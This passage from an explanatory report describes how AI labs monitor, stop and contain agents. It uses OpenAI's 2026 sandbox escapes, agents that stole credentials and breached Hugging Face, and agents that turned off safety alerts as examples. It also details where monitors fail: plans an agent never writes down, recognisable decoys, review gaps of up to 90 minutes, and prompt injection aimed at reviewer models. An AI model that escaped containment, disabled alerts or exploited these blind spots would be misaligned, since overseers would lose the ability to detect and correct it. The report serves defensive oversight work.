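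This advantage is weakest when a company is training its best model yet. Partway through the run, the model inside the sandbox may become better at finding flaws than any model that tested the sandbox beforehand. Repeating the tests with newer versions narrows the gap but can't close it. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

For that reason OpenAI doesn't rely on containment alone. In its August account of the incident, the company says that preventing others will also require better alignment and human control. Suppose that in the example of 30,000 runs, an agent can escape only if it tries to, and only one run in 100 includes a serious attempt. That leaves 300 attempts, and the chance of an escape falls from 95% to about 3%. In early experiments with the instructions and software from its products, OpenAI found a reduction of about this size in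 attacks on infrastructure. However, preventing escapes depends more on the sandbox in tests of hacking ability, where the model is told to attack something, and during training, when the model may not yet have learned to stay within its limits.

These changes have delayed work and raised computing costs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Many other workloads waited while engineers moved them to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment research. The September failure led to another pause, which lasted 11 days. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The red-team exercise was probably cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, its 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million.

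The lost usefulness is harder to measure. OpenAI wants to sell agents that browse the web and operate applications for users, but stored pages go out of date, and a stored copy of a shop or booking site can't respond to everything a user might do. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't specified what those safeguards would be.

An offline web that works badly or lacks material models need for their tasks could also make containment harder. OpenAI found that its agents were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when tools they expected were missing or broken, and the agent in the September incident looked for a way out after its search tool failed.

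## Monitoring and stopping running models, 2026

When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, the company already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged suspicious behaviour. It used this software mainly on the coding agents its staff used, and OpenAI acknowledges that its misalignment monitors weren't running on the cyber evaluations where the break-in began. Staff got their warnings from ordinary security tools, which detected a network scan in June and unusual account activity on July 19. OpenAI has since extended its behaviour monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

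### What there is to watch

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Scans, unfamiliar destinations, large transfers | The purpose of a connection, and often its contents |
| Identity events | New accounts, wider permissions, a credential in use somewhere unusual | Misuse of a credential that the workload normally uses |
| Host events | A program gaining administrator rights or changing system files | Activity inside a virtual machine, which can hide it from security software outside |
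| Tool calls | The commands and web requests an agent chose, in order | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Written reasoning | The plan behind an action, sometimes before the agent acts | Plans that the agent never writes down |
| Internal activations | Patterns linked to a known kind of misbehaviour, even if the text looks harmless | Kinds of misbehaviour that the detector's builders had no examples of |

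Network, identity and host monitoring are older than language models and also work against human intruders. They record what happened but rarely why. If an agent logs in to Hugging Face with a leaked token, the network record looks much like a login by the token's owner. In July, according to OpenAI, an agent considering such a token wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A reviewer could have learned from that sentence that the agent recognized the attack might be unauthorized, which a network log would be unlikely to show.

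Written reasoning is useful for monitoring only as long as models keep writing down what they intend. If training punished a model whenever its reasoning looked bad, the model could learn to leave out its intentions and keep the behaviour. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that all three companies rely on reading their models' reasoning and consider this method fragile. Anthropic avoids training its models against the monitor that searches its training data for cheating. OpenAI has released tests that measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, so that researchers can track changes between models.

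*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations $h_t$ at token $t$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t+b)}}$$

Engineers choose $w$ and $b$ by fitting the probe to examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect. Running the probe takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model, so OpenAI can apply its probes to every token the model generates, as described in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

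Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire sells tools for examining models and built the probes used in the study, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. A probe for reward hacking also may not detect an agent stealing credentials for some other reason. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its own probes can detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

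### Why sequences matter

Many of the steps in the July attack would have looked ordinary on their own. Agents requested packages, created directories, read a public dataset and logged in to a website. A monitor that evaluated each action separately would have had to allow most of them or interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

Suppose three actions each occur in 1% of harmless runs: opening a file of credentials, using an unfamiliar credential and sending out a large amount of data. An alarm triggered by any of the three would go off in about 3% of harmless runs. An alarm that required all three would go off in one in a million harmless runs if the actions were independent. The actions are probably correlated, since a run that moves files between cloud accounts might do all three for good reason, but the combination is still much rarer than any one of them.

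An attack can also span several runs or sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. To recognise such an attack, a monitor has to link the runs, for instance by a credential they share or a place where they all leave messages.

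Finding patterns of misuse across requests requires keeping records, which some customers don't allow. Anthropic offers them *zero data retention*, under which its older safeguards could screen only one request at a time. In November 2026, it launched a beta system that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitors can look for patterns across requests there, and Anthropic says its staff can't read the conversations. The monitors' alerts contain no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversation to find out what happened.

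### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company has a million runs, ten of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It produces

$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \text{ true alerts}, \qquad 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alerts.}$$

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, even though the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless runs. If each alert takes a person half an hour to check, the staff will spend about 500 hours finding nine harmful runs. They may also start dismissing alerts quickly, much as programmers approved nearly every request from their coding agents.

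A second stage can check only the runs that the first has flagged. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the others, about

$$9 \times 0.9 \approx 8 \text{ true}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10 \text{ false}$$

alerts remain. Checking them takes about nine hours, and nearly half are real. The company pays for this by missing two harmful runs instead of one.

These figures assume that the two stages make independent mistakes. If both read the same transcript, the second may misjudge the same runs as the first. If the second stage also flagged half of the first stage's false alarms, 500 would remain instead of ten. The second stage is more likely to make different mistakes if it has other evidence, such as network records.

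Models that check agents' logs raise many false alarms. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in one study, but the auditing produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That might be manageable where cheating is common. If real cases were a hundred times rarer, roughly the same number of false alarms would come with only 20 catches. The auditors also caught 71% to 81% of cases of *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly), but the researchers had created all of those cases themselves.

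A tripwire can have a much lower false-alarm rate. A *decoy credential*, for example, is a fake password or key that gives access to nothing and that no legitimate program uses. Any attempt to log in with it raises an alert. If half the harmful runs tried the decoy and one harmless run in a million did, the company would get five true alerts and one false one. The decoy would miss more harmful runs than the first monitor did, but staff would have time to investigate every alert.

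OpenAI includes "deception-based tripwires" in its plans without describing them. Decoy credentials, one form of tripwire, would probably have worked well in July, when agents collected credentials and tested whether they were valid. They don't help against an agent that never looks for credentials, and a capable agent might recognise a decoy and leave it alone. Staff also have to exclude decoys from the company's own security scans, which would otherwise set off false alarms.

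### From probes to people

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with checks that use few resources and saves the more demanding ones for suspicious cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the automated part into four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

1. **Activation probes** (layer 0) examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, at the price of extra false alarms.
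2. **A reviewer model** (layer 1) reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. **An investigating agent** (layer 2) reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment.
4. **An automated investigation** (layer 3), used for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert someone.
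5. **People** receive the remaining alerts and decide what to do.

The two kinds of investigating agent are security investigators, which look for cases that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying.

The probes may miss things, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. In the example of a million runs, this adds about 50,000 runs to the thousand or so that the probes flagged. A reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 500 false alarms from the random sample, compared with ten from the flagged runs. The investigating agent has to remove most of these before they reach a person.

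The random sample will catch only about one in 20 of the harmful runs that the probes miss. It is more useful for estimating how many they miss. If investigators found three harmful runs in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60.

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex straight to the reviewer, without using the probes first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

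With such a schedule, an action could go unexamined for up to 30 minutes. OpenAI's targets allow another hour for notifying staff and deciding, so an agent could have 90 minutes in total. At the average pace that Hugging Face recorded on July 11, the intruding agents could take about 480 actions in that time.

METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps in its coverage, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. Diario TI reports that the current system alerts people only during working hours for workloads outside frontier training, and that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. This seems narrower than the round-the-clock paging for severe alerts that OpenAI described in August. Limiting alerts to working hours could delay the response to an attack like the one in July, much of which took place on a weekend.

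Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal model use after the fact, using monitor models weaker than the ones being monitored. It reviews only a random 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic in which the break-ins during its cyber evaluations occurred. This kind of review can help a company repair its environment, but it can't stop the run being reviewed.

During training, both individual alerts and the number of alerts can matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks misalignment flags across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or change training. If agents probed their surroundings in 2 out of 10,000 runs early in training and 20 out of 10,000 later, staff would have reason to intervene even if no agent had escaped.

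### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI has published two results suggesting that its new monitors are faster. In one, it replayed the recorded July incident with its current monitors running. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, over 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

With 30 hours to spare, even a slow response would have been early enough. But OpenAI had studied the incident before it ran this test, and during its investigation it used what it had learned to improve its monitor's ability to find the same kinds of behaviour. If the replay used monitors with those improvements, it tested them on the same incident that OpenAI had used to improve them. The test shows that the system can recognise the July attack, but not how often it would recognise a different one.

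A replay also can't show how agents would respond to being monitored. The July agents wrote openly about their plans, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A model that knew about the monitors might write less or work more slowly. The result doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the attack.

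It isn't clear which event OpenAI counted from in the replay. In OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and Hugging Face's machines first disclosed production credentials at 04:38 on July 11, about 76.5 hours later. An alert 30 minutes after that first contact would have come 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI may have counted a later event as the escape, perhaps an agent taking over its virtual machine on July 9. In that case, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the agents' first visits to the internet.

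The second result comes from the live incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached the internet through a misconfigured name service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the first result because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do and the alert had to reach someone who was busy with other work.

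This is still only one case, and a monitor that caught just 5% of such escapes would have had a one-in-20 chance of catching it. There is also a selection problem, because OpenAI can report only the escapes it knows about.

In the September incident, the response was much slower than the detection. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, which was an improvement on July 19 but far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows for the most severe alerts. This appears to have been one of those alerts.

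OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents. It also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal what the monitors miss in ordinary use, and has red teams attack the monitoring to test how well it works against an opponent that adapts. In a simulated attack, unlike in real traffic, a model may recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI has found that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

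### Who can stop a run

The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page OpenAI's security and research staff, who can end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff didn't need to justify keeping a suspicious run going.

How costly this rule is depends on the earlier stages. Let $q$ be the share of alerts that are real, $D$ the damage that a pause prevents in a real case, and $c$ the cost of a pause. Pausing on every alert is worthwhile if

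$$qD > c, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{D}{c} > \frac{1}{q}.$$

After two stages in the earlier example, $q$ is about 45%, so a pause is justified if the damage would be at least 2.2 times the cost of pausing. After one stage, $q$ is 0.9%, and the damage would have to be 112 times the cost. A company with too many false alarms will therefore be under pressure to weaken the rule.

If nobody responds to an alert, the safest default is for the system to stop the run automatically. In August, OpenAI said it was building software to end evaluations when staff don't respond within a short time. This approach, called failing closed, makes a weekend alert less dangerous. A false alarm would then interrupt work overnight, but the loss can be small if the system saves the run's state so that staff can resume it. Ending an agent's session is riskier if the agent is halfway through changing a customer's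 live database, so agent products need a way to undo or finish the change.

Pausing one run may not be enough. In July, agents shared what they had found with other runs, so stopping one would have left the others with the same information. OpenAI is building tools to stop all runs of a certain type, or all that use a particular agent or evaluation task. Such tools need a complete list of what is running. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all workloads involving the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 it found another version of the model still running with little traffic.

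### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has left on other machines. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Responders therefore have to isolate the affected machines from the network, so such a program can't receive instructions or send out data while they investigate.

Operators also have to revoke credentials. Deleting the accounts that an agent has created is not enough if the agent has stolen the key that the system uses to sign new credentials. On July 19, agents used a stolen signing key to regain control of OpenAI's package store. Operators have to replace a stolen key, which also invalidates the tokens of legitimate programs. Working out in advance which services this will break can save hours.

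In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. A rebuild is safer than removing only the changes responders have found, because agents may have made others.

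A rebuild can also destroy evidence. Responders should first copy the disks, logs and transcripts, and the memory too if possible, because some programs leave no trace on a disk. OpenAI preserved the package store's files when it took the store offline on July 5, so investigators could later study the early messages, which the rebuilt store no longer contained.

Investigators then need computing power to read the evidence. METR (2026) estimates that the outside investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of model access. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators' limit had to be raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A company that expects to investigate an incident quickly needs to reserve computing power for the work, preferably to run a model that played no part in the incident.

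### Keeping the monitor out of reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts for a system meant to flag misbehaving models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company was affected and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet. The company was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. An agent without that tendency might still cause the same problem by turning off a noisy alert to get a test to pass.

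Whatever the reason, the agents were able to change the alerts. Anderson's 1972 rule that a checking mechanism must be tamper-proof applies to monitors too. The monitor should run on separate machines with its own credentials, and the workload should be able to send it records but not change or delete them. A coding agent may still have good reason to propose changes to monitoring software, but someone other than the person who assigned the task should approve them before they take effect.

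Running the monitor on a separate machine doesn't help if the workload can stop records from reaching it, so the monitor has to treat missing records as an alarm. If a run should send a record every minute and five minutes pass without one, the system can pause the run until somebody finds the cause. OpenAI is adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its security controls still work. A prober could try a forbidden connection every hour and page staff if no alert followed.

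The reviewer model needs protection because the agent transcripts it reads are untrusted and could contain prompt injections aimed at it. In March 2026, David Rein of METR found that even very basic manipulation could fool some of Anthropic's monitors. A fooled reviewer can do less damage if it has no tools and can't cancel another monitor's alerts. Network and identity records are harder to manipulate this way, provided that ordinary software checks them and the workload can't edit them.
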